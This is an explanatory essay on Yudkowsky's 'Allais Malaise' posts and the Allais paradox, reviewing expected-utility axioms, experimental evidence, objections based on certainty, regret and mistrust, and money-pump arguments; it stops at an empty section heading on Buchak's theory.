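# Yudkowsky's "Allais Malaise" and the Defence of Expected Utility

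## What are the Allais choices, and do people really make them?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, posted the short essay *Allais Malaise* to the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 January 2008. It continues two earlier posts, *The Allais Paradox*, which sets out a pair of choices between gambles, and *Zut Allais!*, which followed about a day later, on 20 January. Many readers thought a common pair of answers to these choices was perfectly sensible, but Yudkowsky thought it was irrational. He wrote the third post because the comments on the second convinced him that he had not stressed the right points.

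The French economist Maurice Allais published the original problem in 1953 as a challenge to expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. Yudkowsky's version asks for a preference between 1A and 1B, and then for a preference between 2A and 2B:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing
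- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing

The Allais pattern is to choose 1A over 1B and also 2B over 2A. 1A is appealing because it is certain to pay, while 1B might pay nothing. Both 2A and 2B will probably pay nothing, so giving up one percentage point of probability seems worthwhile for a prize $3,000 larger.

These choices are hard to reconcile because the second pair is the first pair with a lottery placed in front of it. Suppose a player must first win a draw that succeeds 34% of the time, and gets nothing if it fails. If the prize for winning the draw is 1A, the player's overall chance of $24,000 is 34%, which is 2A. If the prize is 1B, the overall chance of $27,000 is 34% times 33/34, or 33%, which is 2B. Someone with the Allais pattern therefore prefers 1A when sure of getting to play, but prefers 1B when they must win the draw first.

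### Expected utility and the four axioms

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with a single outcome of probability 1. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Expected utility differs from expected dollars. On average 1B pays about $26,206 against $24,000 for 1A, and 2B pays $8,910 against $8,160 for 2A, so a person who cared only about average winnings would choose B both times. Another person might value the first $24,000 greatly and the next $3,000 hardly at all, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 100 for $24,000 and 101 for $27,000. For that person 1A has an expected utility of 100 and 1B about 98, while 2A has 34 and 2B about 33.3, so they would choose A both times. Both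 people are coherent in the sense that some utility function could represent all their preferences through expected utility. No utility function can do this for the Allais pattern.

Why should anyone's preferences take this form? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the usual answer in the 1940s. They began with preferences between gambles, without assuming any utilities, and proved that a suitable utility function exists whenever those preferences satisfy four axioms:

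- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then the agent also prefers a chance *p* of X, otherwise Z, to the same chance *p* of Y, otherwise Z.

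Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The utilities are unique except that the zero point and unit are free choices, just as they are for temperature.

The Allais pattern, preferring 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A, violates the independence axiom. 2A is a 34% chance of getting 1A and otherwise nothing, and 2B is the same chance of getting 1B, so the axiom requires anyone who prefers 1A to 1B to prefer 2A to 2B. The pattern is consistent with the other axioms, since a person can rank the four gambles 1A, 1B, 2B, 2A from best to worst with no gaps or cycles. Allais took the pattern as a reason to doubt independence, whereas Yudkowsky argued that people who violate the axiom expose themselves to a loss.

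### Allais's own problem

Yudkowsky wrote that he had modified the problem slightly to make the arithmetic easier. The change is larger than that suggests, because it moves the problem from one family to another. The economists Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reproduce Allais's best-known example, with prizes in the francs of the time:

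| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 million for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of 100 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, 90% chance of nothing |

This is a common-consequence problem. In the first choice, both options include an 89% chance of 100 million. The second choice replaces that shared part with an 89% chance of nothing and leaves the other 11% unchanged. Under the independence axiom, a part that both options share cannot affect which is better. People who take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second therefore violate the axiom. Leonard Savage, one of the main architects of expected utility theory, did so when Allais put the questions to him.

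Yudkowsky's gambles form a common-ratio problem, in which the second pair multiplies all the winning probabilities of the first by a single factor, here 0.34. Allais also had an example of this kind, described in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022). The first choice is between 100 million francs for sure and a 98% chance of 500 million, and the second is between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. The two families test the same axiom, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

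A common explanation for both is the certainty effect, the tendency to give a small change in probability extra weight when it makes an outcome certain. The step from 33/34 to 1 then feels larger than the step from 33% to 34%. Stecher and co-authors (2020) instead propose an aversion to receiving nothing, and report that their laboratory experiments support this explanation and give weak or no evidence for a certainty effect. Yudkowsky's gambles cannot distinguish the two explanations, because 1A is both the only certain option and the only one that rules out receiving nothing.

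### How many people show the pattern

In *The Allais Paradox*, Yudkowsky claimed that most people prefer 1A to 1B and most prefer 2B to 2A. He also claimed that when the same subjects face both choices, a majority show both preferences. The second claim is stronger, because if 60% of a group choose 1A and 60% choose 2B, as few as 20% may have chosen both.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the most famous experiments in 1979, with hypothetical prizes. In one common-consequence problem, participants first chose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, the same percentages that Yudkowsky later used. Blavatskyy and colleagues list 75 participants for this problem, of whom 58.7% showed the Allais pattern and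 none showed the reverse, which supports both of Yudkowsky's claims.

Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem is closer in form to Yudkowsky's, but its result is less clear. One question offered $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000, and the other offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) report in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that 80% of subjects took the sure $3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000. If the same people answered both questions, between 45% and 65% of them made both of these choices. The raw data are lost, so we can't tell where in that range the true figure lies.

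Later experiments show that people's choices depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the gambles. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, gave 174 undergraduates common-consequence problems with a middle prize of $25,000. A computer varied the top prize until each student found the risky and safe gambles equally good. Students showed the Allais pattern if they needed a bigger top prize in the first pair than in the second. The average was about $49,000 in the first pair and $33,000 in the second. Of the students with usable answers, 44% showed the pattern and 12% showed its reverse.

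Weber then split the outcomes without changing the gambles. For instance, an 11% chance of $25,000 became a 10% chance of $25,000 plus a 1% chance of $25,000. The share with the Allais pattern fell to 30%, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant. A second split, into odd portions such as 5% and 6%, lowered the share to 28%, and 38% showed the reverse pattern. The odd portions did not make the shared part of the gambles easier to see, so the students were probably not just noticing what the options had in common. Weber suggests that they may have followed a simple rule, preferring the gamble with more ways to win. If so, splitting the outcomes overrode the students' usual way of choosing, and the results are weak evidence about what causes the pattern in ordinary displays.

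Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reviewed 81 common-consequence experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The effect appeared in 38 experiments, was absent in 27 and was reversed in 16. It appeared more often with large hypothetical payoffs and with a middle prize close to the top one. In a separate review of 143 common-ratio designs with 14,909 observations, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the common-ratio effect in 85 designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15.

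In these reviews, however, an experiment counts as showing the effect when people with the Allais pattern significantly outnumber people with its reverse, even if both groups are small. Blavatskyy and colleagues tabulate individual choices for 143 common-ratio designs, and more than half of the participants had the Allais pattern in only 18 of them. Yudkowsky's stronger claim therefore holds in only a minority of experiments.

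In the same data, how often people show the Allais pattern depends heavily on the numbers the experimenter chose. In a set of problems with a top prize of $40, 137 people faced the same first choice and four different second choices. When the second choice multiplied the winning probabilities by 0.75, 24 people showed the pattern, compared with 36 at 0.5, 54 at 0.25 and 87 at 0.05. A more transparent display of the same gambles cut those figures to 3, 6, 11 and 41. Another experiment kept the proportions of Allais's own common-ratio example but used smaller, real prizes of $5 and $25. Only 2 of its 80 participants showed the pattern.

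### Preference or noise

Another problem is that people do not always choose the same way twice. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) that ordinary inconsistency can produce the effect in people whose underlying preferences are coherent.

For the person with utilities of 0, 100 and 101, 1A beats 1B by about two units, but 2A beats 2B by only two-thirds of a unit, because the 34% draw shrinks the difference. If momentary error adds a random amount of similar size to the value of every gamble, it will reverse the second preference much more often than the first. A crowd of such people might choose 1A 80% of the time and 2A only 60% of the time. The Allais pattern of 1A and 2B would then be more common than the opposite pattern, although nobody in the crowd actually prefers 2B.

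McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked people for valuations instead of choices. With Yudkowsky's gambles, they would ask what sure sum is exactly as good as 1B, and then what prize, at a 34% chance, is exactly as good as 2B. A coherent person who makes no errors would give the same figure both times, while a person with the Allais pattern would give a higher figure the second time. The researchers ran an online experiment with 900 participants and found no systematic preference of the Allais kind, though individuals varied a good deal.

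Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the verdict depends on where the noise enters. If it affects how much people value the prizes at a given moment, scaling down the probabilities leaves the choice shares unchanged, so the older comparison of choices is fair. Noise can also distort valuations. For risk-averse people with coherent preferences, it can push the average answers to the two questions apart in either direction. They favour testing whether the majority changes sides between the two questions. Under most standard models, error moves a group's choices towards an even split but not past it, so majorities for both 1A and 2B would be evidence of a real preference.

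On that test, 41% of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' own choice data, the figures are 10% and 10%. More noise could still explain a change of majority. If two-thirds of a group prefer the safer option both times, but those people pick it only half the time in the second pair, the majority can flip without anyone having the Allais preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid answer that a standard this lenient would hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated 10,000 sets of choices by agents who violated expected utility. The lenient standard detected 3 of them, and the majority test detected 9,727. That is a good reason to prefer their test, although it cannot rule out heavy, lopsided error in any particular experiment.

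The majority test corresponds to the weaker of Yudkowsky's two claims, that most people prefer 1A and most prefer 2B. Whether this holds for his exact gambles is hard to say. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities on a simulated agent prone to the effect, and only 383 produced it. In all 383, the sure sum was within 20% of the risky option's average payoff. Yudkowsky's $24,000 is within that range, at about 92% of the average payoff of 1B. But 1B wins 97% of the time, and in nearly all the earlier designs the corresponding gamble wins 80% of the time or less. Researchers are still studying how the numbers affect people's choices. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, varied them in both families of problem and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility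 explains.

Most of the readers who objected to the first two posts were more concerned with whether people are wrong to choose this way than with how many do. Under *The Allais Paradox*, some wrote that certainty has a value of its own, and one added a term for it to the utility equation. Others gave the example of a person who needs the money for an operation, or cited the regret and embarrassment of losing a guaranteed $24,000. One said that somebody who foresaw both payments in Yudkowsky's money-pump example would refuse to make the first. Under *Zut Allais!*, readers added that the person running the game might cheat, and that averages are a poor guide to a choice one makes only once.

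## How does the post answer its critics?

Yudkowsky agreed with his readers that either choice can be reasonable by itself. In *Allais Malaise* he objected only to combining 1A with 2B, and a few lines of algebra show why no utility function permits the combination. Let U($x) stand for the utility of receiving x dollars, and measure each prize by how much better it is than nothing. An expected-utility maximizer prefers 1A to 1B when

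U($24,000) − U($0) > 33/34 × [U($27,000) − U($0)]

and prefers 2A to 2B when

0.34 × [U($24,000) − U($0)] > 0.33 × [U($27,000) − U($0)].

Multiply the first line by 34 and the second by 100, collect terms, and both become

U($24,000) − U($0) > 33 × [U($27,000) − U($24,000)].

Both choices therefore depend on whether the step from nothing to $24,000 is worth more to a person than 33 times the further step to $27,000. If it is, they should choose 1A and 2A, and if it isn't, they should choose 1B and 2B. This holds however much a person values money, so an objection succeeds only if it changes the outcomes or the probabilities, or gives a reason to reject expected utility itself.

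### Need and aversion to risk

Readers had said that a person who needs the money for an operation would be right to take the sure $24,000. Yudkowsky agreed. If the operation costs $24,000 and another $3,000 helps very little, the patient should choose 1A, and should also choose 2A, because a 34% chance of surviving is better than 33%. Someone with a million dollars in the bank should choose 1B and 2B. One reader of *The Allais Paradox* had picked 1A and 2B because the money would transform their life, then saw that the same reason favoured 2A and called the second choice a mistake. The reply succeeds against this objection because great need makes the safer option better in both pairs.

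How poor must a person be to prefer the safer options? In *Zut Allais!*, Yudkowsky suggested treating utility as the logarithm of total assets, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Existing assets then decide the choice:

| Existing assets | Utility of the first $24,000 | 33 × utility of the next $3,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5.48 | 3.87 | 1A and 2A |
| $546 | 3.81 | 3.81 | indifferent |
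| $24,000 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 1B and 2B |
| $1,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.097 | 1B and 2B |

The preference switches from A to B at only about $550 in assets. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, to pick A if $24,000 would double your assets, therefore contradicts his own formula. Under that formula, a person who already has $24,000 should strongly prefer B. Preferring A would require a much stronger aversion to risk, such as that implied by a utility equal to minus one divided by the cube of total assets. The error doesn't affect the main argument, which requires only that people answer both questions the same way.

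In the comments on *Allais Malaise*, Don Geddis raised a more general worry. He compared a sure $24,000 with an even chance of $26,000 or $22,000. Someone who values every dollar equally should be indifferent between them, yet real investors demand extra return for accepting risk. Geddis concluded that Yudkowsky had left out volatility and that a clever trader could exploit him. Yudkowsky answered that Geddis had begged the question by assuming that every dollar is equally useful. For most people the next dollar is worth less than the last, and an investor who loses everything can no longer invest. For both reasons, large swings lower expected utility even when the average payoff stays the same.

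Yudkowsky added an example to the post that compares two gambles with even odds. One pays $30,000 or $20,000, and the other pays $26,000 or $24,000. Both average $25,000, but with logarithmic utility the first is as good as a sure $24,495 and the second as good as a sure $24,980. The example takes logarithms of the prizes instead of total assets, against his own advice, but the second gamble is better at any level of wealth. Expected utility therefore allows for risk aversion, because extra money is worth less the more one has. Geddis largely accepted this answer.

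Baccelli and Mongin (2021) explain in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* that Allais himself was making a different point. In both choices of his common-consequence problem, the riskier option adds a 1% chance of winning nothing. In the first choice, this is the only chance of winning nothing, while in the second, both options already carry an 89% chance of it. Allais thought it could be reasonable to give the same 1% more weight when it is the only chance of winning nothing. No utility function for money can represent that extra weight, because expected utility counts each outcome separately, whatever the others are. Yudkowsky's reply to Geddis corrects a misunderstanding of expected utility but doesn't answer Allais.

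### The value of feeling certain

The reader who gave certainty its own value, in a comment under *The Allais Paradox*, added a term, U(Certainty), to 1A. The two inequalities no longer conflict if this term is large enough. Yudkowsky replied in *Zut Allais!* that utilities belong to states of the world, and a probability of 1 is not one. The commenter Nick Tarleton pointed out that the term was probably shorthand for the feeling of certainty. A feeling is a state of the world and can have a utility, so Yudkowsky's first reply does not address this reading of the term.

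His second reply was to ask how much the feeling is worth. He replaced the $24,000 with 24,000 lives and asked whether anyone would sacrifice lives to satisfy an intuition. In *Allais Malaise* he conceded that if feeling good about a decision is "the largest utility you care about", any decision that feels good is the right one. He added that people who care more about winning should use decision theory.

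This concession is too narrow. A person who values every dollar equally might pay $2,500 for the relief of a guaranteed prize. For them, 1A is worth $26,500, slightly more than the $26,206 that 1B pays on average, while 2B still beats 2A by an average of $750. They would therefore choose 1A and 2B, the Allais pattern, even though the prize matters to them almost ten times as much as the relief.

The example of the lives is stronger against people who would choose 1A and 2B at any stakes. If every prize were a thousand times larger, the same person would have to value relief at more than $2.2 million to keep choosing this way. A commenter called Patrick noticed that the supposed value of certainty has to grow in step with the prizes, which is hard to believe of a feeling that lasts a few minutes.

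Other readers appealed to regret. A person who takes 1B and wins nothing knows that 1A would have paid, while a person who takes 2B and wins nothing can suppose they would probably have lost with 2A too. But 1B has only one chance in 34 of winning nothing, so the regret must be very strong to make 1A the better choice. For someone who values every dollar equally, it must be as bad as losing $75,000.

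The regret defence also depends on how the organizer runs the second gamble. Suppose the player must win a 34% draw whichever option they choose, and a player with 2B must then survive a further 1-in-34 chance of losing. A player who loses at the second step knows that 2A would have paid. This happens 1% of the time, so regret worth $75,000 costs an average of $750, which equals 2B's advantage over 2A in expected winnings. Anyone whose regret is strong enough to make them choose 1A should then also choose 2A. Regret can justify choosing 1A and 2B only when losers of the second gamble do not find out what the other option would have paid.

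### Can any pattern be made coherent?

Readers who appeal to relief or regret are redescribing the outcomes, so that "nothing" becomes "nothing, after turning down a sure $24,000". Sometimes this is clearly right. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a person takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake but the smaller of two. These choices look inconsistent if only the size of the slice matters, but they make sense once we know that the person is being polite and never takes the largest slice.

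However, the same method can excuse any pattern of preferences. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome examined the view that no single preference is irrational, although some patterns of preference are. Yudkowsky took this view of 1A and 2B. Broome argued that it fails if people may count any difference between situations as a difference in outcome. Yudkowsky's example of incoherence was somebody who would rather be in Oakland than San Francisco, in San Jose than Oakland, and in San Francisco than San Jose. The incoherence disappears if "San Francisco when I could have been in Oakland" and "San Francisco when I could have been in San Jose" are different outcomes. To criticize any pattern of preferences, one must first say which differences it is reasonable to care about.

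Yudkowsky wrote in *Allais Malaise* that anyone who says different routes to the same result matter emotionally is valuing the brain's habitual way of choosing, whether or not it works. An example in *Zut Allais!* shows why he distrusted such claims. Offered either a sure $400 or an 80% chance of $500 and otherwise $300, most people take the sure $400. Asked instead to imagine that they are already $500 richer and must choose between losing $100 for sure and a 20% chance of losing $200, most take the chance. The final sums are identical in both versions. Tarleton replied that people experience the two versions differently and that a utility function may take this into account, though he said he did not care about the difference himself. A defender of the usual answers has to care about it enough to give up $60 on average for the sure $400.

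A redescription therefore needs some independent support. If relief explains the choice of 1A, the same person should pay a similar amount for similar relief elsewhere. Baccelli and Mongin set a stricter test, requiring that the redescription be developed into a full theory with economists' existing tools. For the Allais problem they tried existing theories of regret and disappointment, but the result either preserved the independence axiom or reproduced the Allais pattern, never both. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers the opposite strategy of keeping the expected-utility rule and putting limits on the utility function. He grants that this may prove inconvenient for a theory of regret. Under either approach, a person must do more than declare that certainty has a value.

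Yudkowsky later softened his position. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he accepted that people have emotions about probabilities, and that these emotions matter if human happiness does. He added that they do not fit the expected-utility formalism, in which a probability is only a number that multiplies a utility. In his example, the choice is between $1 million for sure and a 90% chance of $5 million. He thought a person could have good reason to take the million if the next $4 million would improve their life less than one-ninth as much as the first, but that a minute of reassurance was a poor reason. That last point is a judgement about what is worth wanting, and it is more plausible than the claim that valuing certainty makes no sense.

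Would people stop valuing certainty if they understood the argument? Leonard Savage changed his mind after giving Allais the paradoxical answers. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) reconstruct his reasoning in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. Savage imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each problem, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he picked, so he set them aside. The other 11 tickets offered the same choice in both problems, between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000 and changed his second answer to match.

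Dietrich and colleagues find no fault in this reasoning, but they deny that it would convince everyone with the pattern that they had made an error. Savage had full information when he first answered. He came to trust the ticket table more than the original description, and other people may not. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 59% of the 29 participants gave the paradoxical answers. The researchers showed these people Savage's argument and showed the rest an argument for Allais's side. Most people in both groups kept their original answers, and the argument for Allais's side was slightly more persuasive. The sample was far too small to show which argument is better, but the results don't support the idea that people drop the pattern once somebody explains it.

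### Mistrust

Some readers suspected that the person running the game might cheat. Someone who chooses 1A can check that the $24,000 has arrived, but someone who chooses 1B and loses cannot easily tell whether they were unlucky or cheated. In *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky dismissed this objection in one sentence, saying that if the real probabilities differ from the stated ones, "you can make the answer anything you want".

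He was right that this changes the problem, and a slight suspicion is enough. Suppose a person values every dollar equally, trusts the sure payment and thinks any gamble has a 9% chance of being rigged to pay nothing. The average value of 1B falls from $26,206 to about $23,850, so 1A is now better. The same suspicion reduces the values of 2A and 2B by the same proportion, so 2B stays ahead. This person can coherently choose 1A and 2B, because 2A is no longer a 34% chance of the trusted payment in 1A.

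Mistrust may therefore excuse some people who give the usual answers, but it is doubtful as a general explanation. The experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues reviewed showed the effect more often with large hypothetical prizes, where the experimenter had no money to withhold. Participants might still be suspicious of an imaginary offer out of habit. A trial at a regulated casino would test the explanation better, because the players could trust the odds. Mistrust also does not excuse a person who believes the stated probabilities and still chooses 1A and 2B.

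### The vending machines

Yudkowsky argued that a coherent person can pay for certainty, using the example of someone dying of thirst who has one dollar. One machine charges 90 cents and always delivers a drink, while another charges 75 cents and delivers 99% of the time. The extra 15 cents is worth paying. He wrote that it would also be worth paying if the machines delivered 75% and 74% of the time, because one percentage point is worth the same "whether or not it's the last increment towards certainty".

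Carl Shulman, another commenter on *Allais Malaise*, pointed out that this covers only the benefit. The cost differs between the two cases, because the 15 cents matter only if the buyer lives to spend them. A buyer of the cheaper machine survives 99% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. The more expensive machine is therefore better if surviving is worth more than 99 times as much as the 15 cents in the first case, or more than 74 times as much in the second.

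A dying person passes both tests easily, so the example still works as an answer to people who equate rationality with greed. The difference between the tests matters for a less vital purchase. Someone who values the drink at 80 times the 15 cents should pay extra to go from 74% to 75% but not from 99% to 100%. This pattern is coherent, and it is the reverse of the certainty effect. The independence axiom requires the same choice in both pairs only when the second pair scales down both probabilities by the same factor, for instance from 100% and 99% to 75% and 74.25%. Yudkowsky's Allais gambles, unlike the drink example, keep the ratio between the probabilities constant. The chance of winning is almost three percentage points higher in 1A than in 1B, but only one point higher in 2A than in 2B.

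### Time to prepare

In his reply to Geddis under *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky raised what he thought was the strongest case for the Allais pattern. A person who is certain to receive $24,000 in five years can borrow $18,000 today at 6% interest and be confident of repaying it, which someone who might receive nothing can't safely do. If the payoff is far enough away, 1A may therefore allow useful preparations that the other gambles do not.

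Suppose a player who values every dollar equally can sign a contract today that is worth an extra $3,000 if the prize arrives and costs $120,000 if it does not. With 1A, the player signs and ends up with $27,000. With 1B, signing would lower the average from about $26,200 to $25,600, so the player does not sign, and 1A is better. In the second pair, the chance of winning is only about one in three, so the player would not sign with either gamble, and 2B still has a higher average than 2A. The player therefore chooses 1A and 2B while maximizing expected utility in both choices.

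The defence works only if the player has to make plans before learning the result of the 34% draw. If that draw took place today and the rest of the game five years later, a winner holding 2A could still sign the contract. The second choice would then be the first choice with a lottery in front of it, and the player should choose 2A.

Yudkowsky did not remember hearing this point before, but economists had made the general point decades earlier. In 1972, Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser considered people who must decide how much to spend before a lottery is settled. They showed that such people can maximize expected utility over consumption and still rank lotteries over income in ways that violate the expected-utility axioms.

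In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky accepted that certainty helps with planning, but noted that the benefit normally grows smoothly as confidence rises, with no sudden jump at 100%. In the example above, the contract becomes worth signing once the chance of winning passes about 97.6%. He also allowed the player only one minute before the game, which is too short to plan around the result. Planning could give a person good reason to choose 1A and 2B if the draw and payment were five years away, but it does not justify those choices when payment is immediate.

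## Does the money pump show that the pattern is irrational?

A person may believe the stated odds, expect immediate payment and care only about the money, and still prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Yudkowsky's argument against such a person is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person but together leave them worse off.

His example in *The Allais Paradox* is a game with a switch that can be set to A or B. At noon the organizer rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player gets nothing. Otherwise the organizer checks the switch at 12:05. If it is set to A, the player gets $24,000. If it is set to B, the organizer rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34.

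The switch starts at A. Before noon, leaving it there means choosing 2A, and moving it to B means choosing 2B. A player with the Allais pattern prefers 2B and pays a penny to move the switch. Suppose the die then shows 12. The choice is now between 1A and 1B, and the player, who prefers 1A, pays another penny to move the switch back.

The player loses one cent if the die shows more than 34, which happens 66% of the time. Otherwise the player loses two cents and the switch ends where it began. Someone who never touched the switch would have had the same chance of $24,000 and kept the pennies. Paying twice is therefore a dominated strategy, because leaving the switch alone is better whatever the die shows.

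One commenter objected that a money pump has to run until the pennies turn into millions, whereas the original question was about a single play. The commenter wrote that people would be right to maximize their average winnings over a million plays, but that a single play is different. This is a fair objection to arguments that rely on long-run averages, but the switch argument doesn't, because the player is certain to lose at least a penny in a single game. Another commenter was happy to pay both pennies and compared them to an insurance premium. But insurance pays out in some circumstances, and no roll of the die leaves this player better off for having paid.

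### Three ways to play

Whether the player loses money depends on how they plan ahead. The philosopher Edward McClennen compared three approaches in a 1990 book. A naive player picks the best plan available at each moment without asking whether they will carry it out. A sophisticated player predicts their own later choices and plans accordingly. A resolute player picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

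| Player | Before noon | After winning the noon draw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pays to move to B | pays to move back to A | 2A, minus one or two cents |
| Sophisticated | leaves the switch at A | leaves it at A | 2A |
| Resolute | pays to move to B | leaves it at B | 2B, minus one cent |

Only the naive player loses money for nothing. The sophisticated player gives up 2B, which they prefer, because they know they would not leave the switch at B. The resolute player gets 2B, but if they win the draw, they have to pass up a sure $24,000 that they would have taken if offered a direct choice between 1A and 1B.

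Commenters described both of these escapes in 2008, without using McClennen's names for them. Constant, the reader who would have refused to make the first payment, was describing a sophisticated player. Another commenter imagined a person who decides beforehand that B is better and sticks with it "even if allowed to switch", but who would still take 1A if it were offered unexpectedly. The commenter thought this might seem odd but was not logically inconsistent.

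The switch argument therefore shows that combining the Allais pattern with naive planning is a mistake. To show that the pattern itself is irrational, Yudkowsky would also need an argument against the other two players.

### A pump for players who look ahead

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructed a money pump that works against the sophisticated player in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In terms of Yudkowsky's game, the switch now starts at B, and before noon the organizer offers to lock it there for a penny. If the player refuses and then wins the noon draw, they may move the switch to A for free.

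A sophisticated player with the Allais pattern knows that they would use this opportunity, because after the draw they will prefer 1A to 1B. Refusing the lock therefore amounts to choosing 2A. They prefer 2B minus a penny to 2A, so they pay for the lock. But they could have had 2B without paying if they had refused the lock and left the switch alone, and that would have left them a penny better off however the dice landed.

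The argument needs several assumptions:

- The player prefers 2B to 2A by some margin, so some fee is small enough to be worth paying.
- The player predicts their later choices and reasons backwards from them.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open from there.
- A rational person who knows all the offers in advance does not pay for something they could have kept by refusing every offer.

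The first assumption is hard to deny if the preference is real. The second is less demanding than it looks, because a player who buys the lock has no further choices to make, so the argument does not depend on what they would do after making a mistake.

A critic might question the fourth on the grounds that the penny buys the player protection against their own later choice. Gustafsson accepts that such a payment can be reasonable given the player's preferences. He blames the preferences, since they are the only reason the player cannot rely on leaving the switch alone. A player who ranked gambles by expected utility would never need the lock. This seems right, and it makes Gustafsson's argument a better case against the pattern than the original switch.

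Allais's own common-consequence problem needs a different pump. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets the riskier option from the first pair or the safer option from the second, the two gambles that people with the Allais pattern reject. Whichever they get, they would pay to swap it for the other option in its pair. But across both results of the toss, the swaps leave the overall chance of every prize unchanged. Someone who foresees this will pay a smaller fee in advance to avoid making the swaps, although they could have kept the original gamble for free.

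### Can the player keep to a plan?

A resolute player escapes both versions of the switch game by rejecting the third assumption. They decide before noon that B is best, then leave the switch at B without needing a lock.

Gustafsson asks what this player wants at 12:01, after winning the draw. If they still prefer 1A, leaving the switch at B means acting against their own preference. If making the plan has caused them to prefer 1B, they have avoided the money pump by giving up one of the preferences they were supposed to be defending. They might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is no reason to follow it when the reasons for making it are gone.

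The economist Paul Samuelson and Allais had a similar disagreement at a conference in Paris in May 1952, which Philippe Mongin describes in a 2018 history, also called *The Allais Paradox*. Samuelson argued that if two gambles give the same result when some event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on what each gives when it does. Allais answered that Samuelson was using a preference that holds after the draw to settle a choice made before it. Before the draw, a person faces all the possible results together, and the value of one chance may depend on the others. In the switch game, the player's 66% chance of getting nothing is part of what they evaluate before noon, but it no longer exists at 12:01.

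This explains how someone could have the Allais pattern without being confused, but not which evaluation they should act on when the two conflict. Gustafsson's pump exploits that conflict.

### Allais's rational person

Allais based his case on what rationality requires, not on how ordinary people behave. Mongin shows that nearly everyone at the Paris conference already accepted that expected utility described real people badly. They disagreed over whether a rational person should follow it. By Allais's definition, a rational person can rank their options consistently, uses objective probabilities when these are available, and never prefers a gamble that is worse at every level of winnings. The Allais pattern satisfies all three conditions.

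Savage and Samuelson could reply that this definition leaves out independence, which is what is in dispute. Allais therefore proposed a second test, observing the choices of people generally regarded as rational. He sent questionnaires to selected correspondents and members of his seminar, and later reported that 46% of the answers to his famous problem violated expected utility. The test doesn't help him much, because reputation is a poor measure of rationality and, by his own figures, the majority complied with the theory. Mongin concludes that Allais's reasons for the pattern can at most rebut the charge that it is irrational. They do not show that people who maximize expected utility are making a mistake.

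Savage, who had given Allais the paradoxical answers over lunch at the same conference, came to the opposite view. His table of lottery tickets convinced him that his first preferences contained an error, though Dietrich and colleagues quote him as still feeling "an intuitive attraction" to them.

The economist Ole Hagen pointed out in 1972 that the table depends on a convenient arrangement of the tickets. Savage gave the largest prize to tickets 2 to 11 in both problems. In the second problem he could have given it to tickets 91 to 100 without changing any probability, and the two choices would no longer have looked the same. Mongin therefore calls the reasoning specious, but that is too harsh. Hagen's example shows only that the argument is less persuasive when the tickets are arranged differently. A person who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities must regard the two arrangements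 as equally good, so if Savage's reasoning convinces them in one, they cannot return to the Allais pattern in the other.

### Buchak's theory

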